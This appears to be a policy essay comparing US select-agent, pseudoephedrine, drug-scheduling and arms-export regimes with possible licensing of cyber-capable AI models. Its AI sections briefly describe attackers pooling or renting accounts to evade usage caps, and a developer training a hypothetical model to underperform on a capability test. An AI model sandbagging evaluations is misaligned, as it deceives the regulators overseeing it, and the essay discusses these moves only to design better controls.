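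The security risk assessment did not exist in 2001, so the letters do not show that it failed. But Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after the checks began in 2003, and he had no criminal record to find. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which circulated mainly among research laboratories. Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the attacker probably either had legitimate access to a laboratory or got the bacteria from someone who did.

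The program addresses this problem mainly by requiring monitoring of staff with access to Tier 1 agents. This monitoring depends on colleagues' willingness to report one another, and the published figures don't show how often it has stopped anyone.

### Live anthrax from a licensed laboratory

In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that killed spores with radiation and supplied them to other laboratories for research and testing detectors. The Defense Department then found live spores in 17 of 33 batches in Dugway's stock. Over about a decade, shipments from these batches had reached nearly 200 laboratories, some of them second-hand, in all 50 states and several other countries. Nobody is known to have become ill.

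Dugway was a registered facility with vetted staff, and nobody there meant any harm. Technicians irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, but the radiation did not work reliably, and their checks for survivors were too weak to reveal this. The select agent rules do not apply to an agent that a laboratory has killed by an accepted procedure. Because the spores were thought to be dead, live anthrax was shipped without anyone having to approve it, to recipients who didn't need a registration.

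CDC's 2024 proposal would require a signed certificate to accompany every transfer of killed material, even within one institution. The agencies were still considering further safety and security rules when they announced the list changes that took effect in January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

AI companies rely on a similar test when they release a model to everyone because its safeguards appear to block dangerous requests. If the test is wrong, vetting the users of their restricted models does not help.

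### Agents nobody had registered

Since 2003, institutions have reported at least 100 discoveries of select agents they were not registered to possess. According to CDC, many of the samples belonged to researchers who had left without handing them over. Some were labeled with obsolete names for the pathogen, and others came from laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the rules existed.

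These are only the samples that someone found and reported, so the true number is presumably higher. They also show why it is hard to license a good after people have been using it freely. The government could write to every laboratory in the country, but a laboratory cannot register a vial it has forgotten. In September 2026 the agencies proposed a standard form for reporting such discoveries, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026).

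### What the rules cost research

Scientists worried that the 2002 law would drive people out of the field. In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for signs of this. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after the law, and tracked who wrote them and which institutions worked together. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

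After 2002 both fields had more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions, and the work did not become concentrated in a few large laboratories. Authors entered and left both fields faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The largest change was that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in American research funding.

It is hard to say how much of that increase the rules caused, because biodefense funding rose steeply after the anthrax letters, at almost the same time as the rules arrived. Some of the new money probably went to buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers, and papers take years to follow a grant. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable rise in funding, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money. The study also covers only two pathogens. It is reasonable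 evidence that close licensing didn't stop research, but weaker evidence of how much licensing added to the cost.

The burden may still discourage some laboratories. The number of registered institutions fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, although the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

### Lists, risk assessments and AI

Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge that the program has done good overall. One of their main pieces of evidence is that by 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered, it had suspended or revoked the access of about 10. This is suggestive, but those cases built up over more than a decade, so 10 in 300 is not an annual rate. A suspension also shows only that inspectors found a serious violation, and we don't know how many would have led to harm. Their finding that the program had stopped about 10 restricted experiments by late 2021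 is more direct evidence, since those experiments were dangerous enough to need special permission. They also interviewed three former CDC officials, who thought registration was very effective but had worked on the program.

They are more critical of the list. Inspectors can apply a checklist consistently, and it works well when everyone knows what the hazard is and how to contain it. But the worst biological risks may come from engineered pathogens, which are not on a list of known ones. The program has added some, such as hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, if a laboratory has deliberately given one of them the features that make SARS virulent. But officials can add such an entry only once they have thought of the experiment. The White House's 2024 policy on enhanced pathogens was broader, but it was to apply through the terms of federal grants, so it would not bind a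 privately funded laboratory.

Canada combines a list of known dangerous pathogens, which have stricter rules, with a general duty to assess risk. Anyone doing potentially dangerous pathogen research there needs a license, even if the pathogen is new. To get a license, an institution must assess the risks of its work, from planning to publication, and explain how it will control them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think this is the better model for AI, though they warn that even experts disagree about how dangerous a pathogen that does not yet exist would be. They suggest that regulators may also need to slow or pause development when an assessment is that uncertain.

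Their preference for the Canadian approach seems right for cyber-capable models, and the case for it is stronger there than in biology. Plague stays the same organism for decades, but a list of AI models would be out of date within months, and the agencies took almost five years to remove *Brucella* from their list. Drug law has faster ways to add a new substance, but they also start from substances that someone has identified, so a license for AI models would have to define its tiers by what a model can do.

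A model's danger is also easier to measure than an imagined pathogen's. Before release, a developer can run the finished model on real software and count the exploits it writes, whereas making an engineered virus to find out how dangerous it is would create the danger. Users may later get more out of the model than the testers did, so the assessment would need to be repeated after release. The government would also need inspectors able to check these assessments, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya warn that such inspectors may be harder to hire than those for the select agent program.

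## Purchase limits on pseudoephedrine

The law puts the duties for sales of pseudoephedrine, the methamphetamine ingredient in cold medicine, on shops rather than buyers. A university can put its plague researchers through an FBI check, but there are too many people buying cold medicine to check them all. In 2011, pharmacies in just 11 states recorded more than 15 million pseudoephedrine purchases.

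### The 2005 Act

Congress restricted ordinary cold medicine only after several earlier laws had each left a gap, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). A 1988 law covered pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not as tablets. Laws in 1996 and 2000 restricted large sales of tablets but exempted blister packs. Each time, methamphetamine producers switched to a source that was still unregulated, and by 2004 many were using ordinary cold medicine. Police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents that year, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013). The count includes dump sites and seized equipment as well as working laboratories.

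Oklahoma restricted retail sales of pseudoephedrine in 2004, and 34 other states had followed by 2006. In March 2006 the President signed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which set minimum restrictions nationwide. The rules in DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) took effect that September.

A shop must keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The buyer shows a government photo ID, writes their name, address and the time of the sale in a logbook, and signs it. The shop checks the entry against the ID, adds the product and quantity, and keeps the record for two years. The sale of a single very small packet does not have to be logged. Shops certify themselves by training their staff and telling the DEA they have done so, and each store needs its own certificate, as DEA's *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act* explains. The DEA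 also registers manufacturers and importers, charges them the same fees as manufacturers and importers of scheduled drugs, and sets quotas for how much pseudoephedrine they may make or import.

No one may buy more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine in a day or 9 grams in 30 days. *Preventing the Retail Diversion of Pseudoephedrine*, a DEA leaflet for shops, converts the daily limit into 36 twelve-hour tablets. A patient takes two a day, so the daily limit covers 18 days of treatment and the monthly limit about 45. A limit has to be high enough for the heaviest legitimate user, and most people need much less. Methamphetamine producers went after the allowance that other buyers left unused.

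### Linking the logbooks

With paper logbooks, someone could buy the daily limit at one pharmacy and then again at the next. From 2006, some states linked shops electronically, and by December 2012, 17 states were using the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx). Manufacturers of pseudoephedrine products pay for the system. They had a commercial reason to do so, since tracking let their products stay on sale without a prescription.

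The clerk enters the buyer's details and the amount of pseudoephedrine into NPLEx, an electronic sales log. NPLEx adds up that person's purchases in every participating state and flags the sale for refusal if it would break the limit. The clerk can override the refusal if, for example, the customer threatens violence. In 2011 the system blocked about 435,000 sales, roughly one for every 36 that went through.

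Police could also use the records to find suspects. Officers in Tennessee set an alert on someone they suspected, received an email when that person bought pseudoephedrine, and learned that the buyer had sold it to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi. But blocking sales made some investigations harder. Earlier systems in Tennessee and Indiana had let police identify people who exceeded the limit, and the violation could support a search warrant. Officers told GAO that the people involved were harder to identify once NPLEx began blocking those sales.

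### Smurfing

Producers got around the limit by smurfing, which means splitting purchases among many people or shops so that each purchase stays under it. They recruited relatives, students, homeless people and others to buy boxes within the legal limit and hand them over. A box that cost $7 or less resold for $30 to $100. The average box in the NPLEx data held about two grams, so one person could legally buy four boxes a month, which would resell for a profit of roughly $90 to $370.

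A limit per person restricts total supply only if the number of buyers is also limited. Otherwise, someone who wants more can recruit other buyers, and the limit only adds the cost of one recruit for every nine grams. That cost was low because almost any adult with an identity card could buy the drug. The database does not block these purchases because each one is within the limit.

Some buyers also used false identity cards. In 2012 a traffic stop in Tennessee exposed a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities to buy 664 grams over nine months. The tracking system had blocked one of their purchases. Eight people using their real names could have bought 648 grams in that time without breaking the federal limit, so the false names may have done more to hide the buyers than to increase the amount they bought.

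Laboratory incidents rose steeply in the three states that had tracked sales the longest.

| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |

National incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007, after the sales limits arrived, and then climbed past 15,000 in 2010, so blocking sales clearly didn't prevent the increase. The rise might have been even steeper without tracking. A technique for making very small batches with less pseudoephedrine also spread from 2007, and it inflates the count, because a user making a few doses in a bottle counts as much as a large laboratory.

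### Prescription laws in Oregon and Mississippi

Requiring a prescription makes it harder to use recruits to get around purchase limits, because each one needs a doctor's approval. Oregon introduced this requirement in July 2006 and Mississippi in July 2010. Tennessee considered it but chose electronic tracking "after much debate", according to the Tennessee Comptroller (2013).

Incidents in Mississippi fell 66 percent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. Some of that fall may reflect less reporting, because the DEA had no money to clean up laboratories for much of 2011 and local police therefore had less reason to report them. In Oregon, incidents had already dropped nearly 63 percent in the year before the prescription law. They kept falling afterwards, but from 2005 to 2011 they also fell 76 percent in California and 94 percent in Washington, neither of which had such a law.

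GAO tried to isolate the Oregon law's effect with a statistical model that adjusted for distance from Mexico, police presence, drug arrests and other differences between states. It found that the law was associated with a fall of more than 90 percent in the rate of laboratory incidents. Two 2012 studies, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Strauberg and Sharma, had found no such effect. GAO attributed the disagreement to different models and versions of the data. The evidence that the law helped is moderate at best, because there was only one state to study and its neighbors improved almost as much.

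Buyers could also cross the state line. People with Mississippi identity cards made more than 172,000 purchases in neighboring states after those states joined NPLEx. Some of these buyers were ordinary patients, but a Mississippi sheriff's office believed that a substantial share of the purchases went to methamphetamine laboratories. Arkansas and Alabama then passed laws that in effect extended the prescription rule to visitors from Mississippi.

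The burden on patients is hard to measure. Sales and prescriptions in Mississippi dropped from about 749,000 packages in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, but nobody knows how many of the missing packages would have gone to methamphetamine producers and how many to people with congestion who used something else instead. Oregon and Mississippi both dropped the prescription requirement in January 2022 and returned to sales by pharmacists, with identification and tracking.

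### What happened to the drug supply

The strongest evidence that precursor control can reduce drug use comes from 1995, when the federal government disrupted the supply of precursors to methamphetamine producers. This was one of the largest disruptions to any illegal drug market in a rich country. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55 percent. The paper found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. Producers replaced the lost supply in less than two years. The price recovered within four months, and most of the other measures were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

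The retail limits had a smaller effect. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states introduced limits at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare monthly figures in states that had just introduced them with figures in states that had not, allowing for permanent differences between states and for national trends. The limits reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36 percent. The number of the largest laboratories fell less, and that fall could have been due to chance, so the researchers estimated that production capacity within a state fell by only about a quarter.

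Yet the price of methamphetamine hardly moved, and its purity, if anything, rose slightly. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not change significantly, and neither did drug arrests. The tests are imperfect measures because they detect use in the past few days but reveal little about the amount. The workplace data also stop in April 2006, too early to track the states that acted last. But the price, purity and arrest data also show no sign of a shortage.

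The DEA estimated from seizures that imports from Mexico already made up about half of the American supply in 2004. By a rough calculation, cutting domestic capacity by a quarter would therefore have removed about an eighth of the total, which importers could plausibly replace.

### Production moves to Mexico

Displacement occurs when production or demand moves to a source that the control does not reach. This happened twice with methamphetamine production. Large laboratories in Mexico first took over from those in the United States. Mexico then restricted pseudoephedrine too, banning nearly all of it in 2008, and producers there switched to a method that does not need it.

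In 2013, GAO described that method's product as typically half as potent as the old method's, and the method accounted for only 26 of the American laboratories that police seized from 2008 through 2011. A decade later, it had almost replaced the old method. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* reports that producers had used some version of it to make more than 98 percent of the seized samples that government chemists analyzed, and that average purity was near 95 percent. As governments restricted the chemicals for the new method, producers switched to less controlled ones.

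*Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* reports that cheap, very potent Mexican methamphetamine spread across North America, especially from 2015, and replaced the domestic product. In 2024 American law enforcement seized 133,392 kilograms of methamphetamine, slightly less than the year before, including 79,070 kilograms from the southwest border. Diario de Yucatán's *ONU evidencia que cárteles mexicanos lideran la producción de metanfetaminas* (2026) reports that the United Nations still considers Mexican cartels the leading producers.

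American overdose deaths involving psychostimulants, a group that consists mostly of methamphetamine, also rose, from 2,266 in 2011 to 34,855 in 2023, according to *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Stimulants*. They fell to about 26,000 in 2025, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), out of the 69,973 overdose deaths from all drugs reported in CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Most of the earlier increase came from deaths that also involved opioids, so the trend partly reflects the spread of fentanyl. Seizures and purity are better evidence that methamphetamine itself is still plentiful.

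Mexican production was growing before 2004 and had advantages of scale that small American laboratories could not match, so the purchase limits can't be blamed for all of this. But they probably helped Mexican producers by removing some of their competition. Something similar seems to have happened in the Czech Republic, another market with many small producers. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organized crime became more involved after the government restricted precursors, with no clear improvement in arrests or poisonings.

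### Fewer laboratories, fires and exposed children

The limits still did some good. A methamphetamine laboratory can burn the people inside, poison their children and contaminate the building, regardless of who uses the drug. Police reports from 2002 through 2011 list more than 21,000 children affected by laboratories. Tennessee took 1,625 children from homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011 and spent about $70 million on their foster care. Cleaning up an average site cost $2,500 to $10,000, not including repairs to the building.

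If the limits reduced the number of laboratories by 36 percent, they prevented a good deal of this harm even though people used as much methamphetamine as before. Part of the gain disappeared as smurfing spread. American laboratories later became rare again, but the DEA attributes that partly to Mexican competition. A policy can be worth having even if it fails to reduce drug use, but whether the early gain justified the inconvenience to millions of patients depends on how one values that gain.

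### Usage limits on AI accounts

An AI company could similarly cap the number of requests each account can make to a hosted model in a day or a month. A cap would slow down someone searching a large body of software for flaws. But the amount of use is weaker evidence of a person's purpose here than at a pharmacy, where patients need a few dozen tablets and methamphetamine producers need far more. A company checking its own software may need as many requests as an intruder, or more, so a tight cap would hinder defenders at least as much. The AI company would do better to set low caps for unverified accounts and raise them for users it has vetted.

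Attackers could respond by smurfing, either pooling the allowances of several accounts or renting accounts from their owners. If opening an account takes only an email address, recruits cost almost nothing. Vetting makes recruitment more expensive, because there are far fewer security engineers than people with driver's licenses, and an engineer who rents out an account risks their career. Attackers could also divide the work among several AI companies so that each saw only part of it. The companies could share records, as pharmacies do through NPLEx, but this would give competitors information about their customers and perhaps about unpatched flaws in those customers' systems.

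Displacement is harder to prevent. People who reach the limits on one company's model can turn to a foreign provider or download a model with released weights. Those alternatives may be less capable, which gives the limits some value for a while. But the Mexican producers' method was also inferior when they adopted it, and a regulator who judged it by its early product would have badly underestimated it.

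The comparison fails because the provider of a hosted model can read the requests, whereas a pharmacist sees only that a patient and a smurf (someone buying for a meth producer) want the same box. If twenty accounts each ask about a different part of the same company's network, the provider can connect them even though each has a different owner and is under its cap. It can then question the account holders or watch the accounts, which would avoid the problem that police in Indiana and Tennessee had when automatic blocking hid their suspects. Watching is risky because one more answer could complete a working exploit. A cap helps mainly by slowing the work, which gives the provider more time to notice the pattern.

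## Emergency scheduling and analogue laws for designer drugs

A designer drug is made to resemble a controlled drug without being on the list of controlled drugs. The *World Drug Report 2026*, from the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the world market in 2024, including 118 first identified that year. Countries have reported nearly 1,400 in total, according to ISSUP's *UNODC Current NPS Threats*. Any list of controlled drugs therefore soon goes out of date, and a list of AI models would too.

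### The ordinary route

The scheduling procedure in Title 21 of the U.S. Code starts with the DEA asking the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation. Officials weigh eight factors, including the drug's potential for abuse, its effects on the body, how people misuse it and whether it causes dependence. If HHS recommends against control, the DEA cannot schedule the drug. Otherwise, the DEA proposes a rule and must offer a hearing before finalizing it.

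The law gives HHS no fixed deadline to finish a medical review. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that the DEA requested reviews of 16 chemical relatives of fentanyl in April and October 2019. HHS finished 11 in July 2020 and four in March 2021, and was still working on the last. The completed reviews therefore took between nine months and almost two years, and the DEA still had to write its rule afterward.

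### Temporary scheduling

Congress created a faster procedure in 1984. Under section 811(h), the DEA can put a substance in Schedule I if it finds this necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, the scale of abuse and the risk to public health. The agency publishes a notice, informs HHS and waits at least 30 days before issuing the order. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year while it works on a permanent rule. Courts cannot review the order.

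DEA officials told GAO that a temporary order for a new fentanyl analogue typically took over a year, and that more analogues appeared in the meantime. The agency spent most of that time gathering evidence of actual or potential harm, which is difficult when few laboratories can detect the drug. The procedure therefore tends to start after people have died. While reviewing 17 substances, the DEA collected information on at least 492 overdose deaths from a limited number of jurisdictions.

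The expiry date on temporary scheduling helps to correct mistakes. In September 2002 the DEA temporarily scheduled TFMPP, a drug that sellers combined with another drug and promoted as an alternative to ecstasy. It removed TFMPP from the schedule in March 2004, after HHS did not recommend control. In 1986 it had also removed two fentanyl analogues, which it had listed the year before because of their structure, after further study found no evidence that people would abuse them.

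### The Analogue Act and *McFadden*

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 lets prosecutors act against a drug before it is listed. The law treats an unlisted substance, called an analogue, as a Schedule I drug if it meets three conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. It must have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. It must also be intended for human consumption.

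The words "substantially similar" cause most of the difficulty. NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief from an association of defense lawyers, argued that courts apply markedly different tests of structural similarity because scientists have not agreed on one. Experts also have to extrapolate an unknown drug's effects, because they can't ethically test it on people. Each side calls its own chemists, and the jury chooses between them. Federal prosecutors told GAO about three cases involving the same substance, which counted as an analogue in two but not in the third. Officials in two of the four U.S. Attorney's offices that GAO interviewed said they avoided the act when they could. One alternative is to charge the defendant over a listed drug from the same case.

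Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. Some of his labels said "not for human consumption", and others said the product contained no analogues of certain controlled drugs. The trial judge told the jury it could convict McFadden if he knowingly distributed a substance with effects like these and intended people to consume it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts.

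In 2015 the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, the government must prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It can show that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what the substance was. Or it can show that he knew which analogue he had and what features made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the act. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made a difference.

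McFadden also argued that the act would be unconstitutionally vague without a stricter knowledge requirement. The Court replied that requiring knowledge at all already reduces vagueness. Chief Justice Roberts doubted the second route to a conviction, since someone can know exactly what a drug is without knowing that it is controlled. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

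### Scheduling a whole class

DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2017), published on December 29, announced that the agency would schedule fentanyl's relatives as a group. The DEA (2018) issued the order 39 days later. It covered every unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule, such as replacing one of its rings with another. The definition does not depend on a substance's effects. A new compound that fits it is a Schedule I drug as soon as it is made, even if nobody at the DEA has heard of the compound. DEA's *Chemical names of previously controlled fentanyl related substances* (2019) named five compounds that the order had already covered for 14 months.

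The DEA could not easily make the order permanent because HHS doubted that it could evaluate a class of thousands of possible compounds, many of which nobody had made. Congress extended the order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), before the HALT Fentanyl Act added the definition to Schedule I in July 2025. Under the act, the DEA may publish a list of compounds in the class, but a compound missing from the list is still illegal if it fits the definition.

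### What happened to fentanyl analogues

Police laboratory reports of fentanyl analogues that the DEA had not listed by name fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019, mostly because the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name shortly before the class order. The later figure leaves out 5,065 reports of those 11. With them included, the fall is about 17 percent instead of almost 90 percent. Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, listed or not, rose from 28,464 to 43,967.

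The better evidence that the order worked is the number of new analogues. The DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after. The later ones were also much rarer. Acryl fentanyl, one of the earlier group, accounted for more than four times as many reports in 2016 and 2017 as all 12 later ones combined. One would expect both changes if the order removed the reward for inventing another variant.

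GAO did not try to establish the cause, however, and China was tightening its own rules at the same time, controlling fentanyl analogues as a class in May 2019. American customs officers seized fentanyl or its analogues arriving from China 352 times in fiscal 2018 and ten times in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period.

Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that provisional overdose deaths exceeded 93,000 in 2020, two years into the class order. That figure is a poor test of the order because fentanyl itself was in Schedule II and outside the class. In 2018 deaths involving fentanyl rose while deaths involving its analogues fell, which suggests that traffickers went back to fentanyl. The order may well have discouraged new analogues without making the opioid supply safer.

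Traffickers also moved to nitazenes, potent opioids that differ structurally from fentanyl and so fall outside the fentanyl definition. In England and Wales, deaths linked to nitazenes almost quadrupled within a year and reached 195 in 2024, according to Modern Ghana's *Europe faces growing threat from synthetic opioids and new drugs, report warns*. China controlled nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and laboratories then detected more orphines, a third family. The UNODC (2026) describes this as consistent with "adaptive substitution". The most common orphine, cychlorphine, is stronger than fentanyl and has appeared in 78 fatal overdoses. But it had been spreading since 2024, so China's ban can't have started the trend.

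### Harmless members of the class

A structural definition can also be too broad and cover inactive compounds. By March 2021 HHS had evaluated 15 compounds in the fentanyl class and found that all were active opioids with high abuse potential. But these had turned up in forensic laboratories, and traffickers have little reason to sell an inactive drug. The thousands of untested compounds probably include some inactive ones.

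Some drugs in the class may even be useful. The DEA had individually listed 31 fentanyl analogues that would otherwise have fallen within the class, and it put five of them in Schedule II because they have medical uses. One is remifentanil, which anesthetists use during surgery. If remifentanil had been discovered after 2018, it would have started in Schedule I.

Researchers told GAO that this discourages work on such compounds. The DEA replied that it had approved all 28 scientists who applied to study them. Its median decision time was 56 days, though one decision took 216, and approvals from states and universities could bring the total to more than a year. The approval rate excludes scientists who chose an easier subject instead of applying. The HALT Fentanyl Act has since eased the research rules, but it did not create a quick way to remove a harmless compound from the schedule. A federal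 working group had proposed one in 2019, with a review of four factors instead of eight and a 90-day deadline for the DEA to act on compounds with no abuse potential.

Defense lawyers and civil rights groups also object that, while the Analogue Act requires prosecutors to prove that a drug has a similar effect, the class definition lets them convict someone for selling a compound that has none. The DEA preferred a purely structural test because a chemist can apply it straight away. HHS officials saw an advantage in adding a test of the drug's action, since fewer compounds would need to be removed later. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2019 bill that would have dropped the structural test and covered any drug that activates the main opioid receptor. The bill would have included nitazenes and orphines, but someone would have had to test each new compound first.

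### Britain's ban and New Zealand's licenses

In May 2016 the United Kingdom adopted a much broader ban, based on a substance's effect. The Psychoactive Substances Act prohibits the supply of any substance that alters a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Sellers can't avoid the ban by changing the molecule. Shops largely stopped selling "legal highs", although street dealers took over some of the trade. Britain also kept its lists of controlled drugs. It still writes structural definitions for the most dangerous groups, including nitazenes, and its drug advisers have now recommended one for orphines.

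New Zealand tried to license new drugs in 2013. Manufacturers could sell a product if they showed that it posed no more than a low risk of harm, and some products already in shops received interim approval. After public complaints about those products, Parliament canceled the interim approvals in May 2014 and barred the regulator from relying on animal tests as evidence of safety. Manufacturers then had no practical way to show that a drug was safe enough to test on people, and no product received full approval in the following decade.

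### Four ways to list an AI model

The drug laws suggest four ways to write a capability list, which determines the AI models that need a license. Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron on March 1 and plans to release it to everyone on April 1. In the developer's tests, Heron writes working exploits for 60 of 100 known flaws in common software. Osprey, an older model that the government already restricts, writes them for 55.

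The government can list models by name, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Such a list is clear, and adding a single model takes only a letter. But Heron is not on the list, so its release is lawful unless officials add it within the month. If they do, the developer can train Heron a little further and sell the result as a new model. Taking models off the list is also slow, because officials must reconsider each name and have little reason to hurry.

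**A benchmark threshold.** A rule covering any model that exploits at least 50 of the 100 flaws would work like the fentanyl class. It would apply to Heron as soon as someone ran the test, and to models that don't exist yet. But a score is less definite than a molecular structure. Heron might exploit 60 flaws with ten attempts at each but only 45 with one, so the rule would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. The developer could also train Heron to do badly on those particular flaws, which is a reason to keep the test set secret.

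Keeping the test secret would not close the gap that nitazenes illustrate, because a model could score poorly and still be excellent at something the test does not measure, such as moving through a company's network with stolen passwords. The threshold would also need regular review, because restricting Heron achieves little once anyone can download a model that scores 60.

The rule could define the models it covers by their effect, as any model "able to find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software with little human help". It would apply from the day of release, and the developer couldn't escape it by renaming Heron or training it for the test. But the developer's expert could argue that Heron only exploited flaws that people had already found. The government's expert would disagree, and a court might not decide until a year after the release. Removing a model from the rule has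 the same problem, because a developer who thinks the model is harmless must persuade the same experts.

If a conviction depends on what the developer knew about the model, as it would under a knowledge requirement like the one in *McFadden*, a developer is legally safer without test results. A rule based on effect would therefore need a separate duty to test.

The export rules have a temporary holding category, 0Y521, for sensitive items that no existing entry covers. An entry lasts a year unless the Commerce Department renews it. In 2020 the department used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests using it for AI. Once officials identify the technical features that concern them, they could publish them in 0Y521 so that every developer knows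 the threshold.

If Heron's developer sends its results to the government on March 1, officials could publish an entry before April 1. They should be able to move faster than the DEA because a developer can measure a model before anyone uses it, while the DEA often had to gather evidence from overdoses. How vague the entry is, and how easily developers can get around it, depends on whether officials identify the model by name, score or description. The main advantage is that the restriction ends by default, as it did for TFMPP. Congress renewed the "temporary" fentanyl order ten times, however, so this protection depends on how strictly renewals are limited.

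The most promising combination is a required test with a threshold that automatically puts a model into the holding category. Officials would then have a year to decide whether the model needs a license. They could also add a model that scores low but is dangerous in other ways, and they would have to say in advance what evidence would get a model released from the category. New Zealand's law offered manufacturers a route to market but left them without a usable test. An AI rule could easily do the same if it required developers to prove that no user would ever misuse a model.

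## ITAR registration and export licenses for arms

An American company that makes a missile part must register with the State Department every year, even if it sells the part only to the US Army. To send the part, or even a drawing of it, abroad, the company also needs authorization for that transfer. Registration and authorization are the two layers of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers. The ITAR control information and expertise as well as physical things, which are the main focus of the drug and pathogen regimes.

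### A drawing in Ohio

The regulations apply to everything on the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories, including firearms, warships and military aircraft. The list also included encryption software until the 1990s. Any item on the list is a defense article, and the Code of Federal Regulations counts technical data as one too. Technical data means information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a listed item, such as blueprints or instructions, as well as software directly related to the item. It excludes published information and the general principles that schools and universities teach.

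A defense service is assistance to a foreign person with a defense article, such as design work or training. An engineer can provide a defense service without handing over any documents. The State Department confirmed in 2025 that an American company may need approval to advise Australia's defense department even if it uses only information the Australians supply.

Under the ITAR, immigration status serves as a crude proxy for the risk that someone will pass on controlled technology. Suppose a US company makes a valve for a fighter engine and employs an engineer who was born in Iran, became a Canadian citizen and works in the United States on a visa. If a colleague shows her a drawing of the valve, the company has made a deemed export, a release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The ITAR treat this as an export to every country where she has ever held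 citizenship or now has permanent residency, in this case Canada and Iran, and Iran is a proscribed destination. If she had a green card, the company could show her the drawing without a license, because permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

The rules depend more on who can read the drawing than on where it is stored. Giving a foreign person a password that opens it also requires authorization. But the company can store an unclassified drawing on a server in most foreign countries without a license if it uses strong end-to-end encryption and gives no third party the key.

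### Registration and its price

Anyone who makes a defense article, even once, must register, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration*. Exporters and brokers must register as well. Registration lets the government know who is in the business. A senior officer states whether any of the company's executives or directors have been charged with or convicted of certain crimes, and whether foreigners own or control the company. Registration takes about 30 days, down from 45 before 2022.

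About 14,500 companies and other bodies are registered under ITAR. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) set the registration fees that took effect in January 2025. Each registrant's fee depends on how many favorable determinations, mostly approved license applications, it received in a recent 12-month period.

| Tier | Registrant | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New, or no favorable determinations | $3,000 |
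| 2 | One to five | $4,000 |
| 3 | More than five | $4,000 plus $1,100 for each one above five |

A company with 25 favorable determinations pays $4,000 plus 20 times $1,100, or $26,000. Under the old formula it would have paid $6,500. The department expected the new fees to raise about $67 million a year, roughly double the old total, to cover a budget of nearly $60 million. Of the roughly 26,000 applications the department expects each year, more than 22,000 come from Tier 3 companies, so they pay most of the increase.

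Small manufacturers objected. One said the basic fee would take 1 percent of its revenue although it exported nothing. The department offered companies in that position a $500 discount for a year. Another commenter said that companies often apply for a license when they are unsure whether they need one, and that charging for each approval discourages this. The department replied that they could ask for an advisory opinion instead. That objection still seems right, because a regulator should want companies to bring it doubtful cases, and the new formula makes it more expensive to apply when unsure.

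### One license, from purchase order to resale

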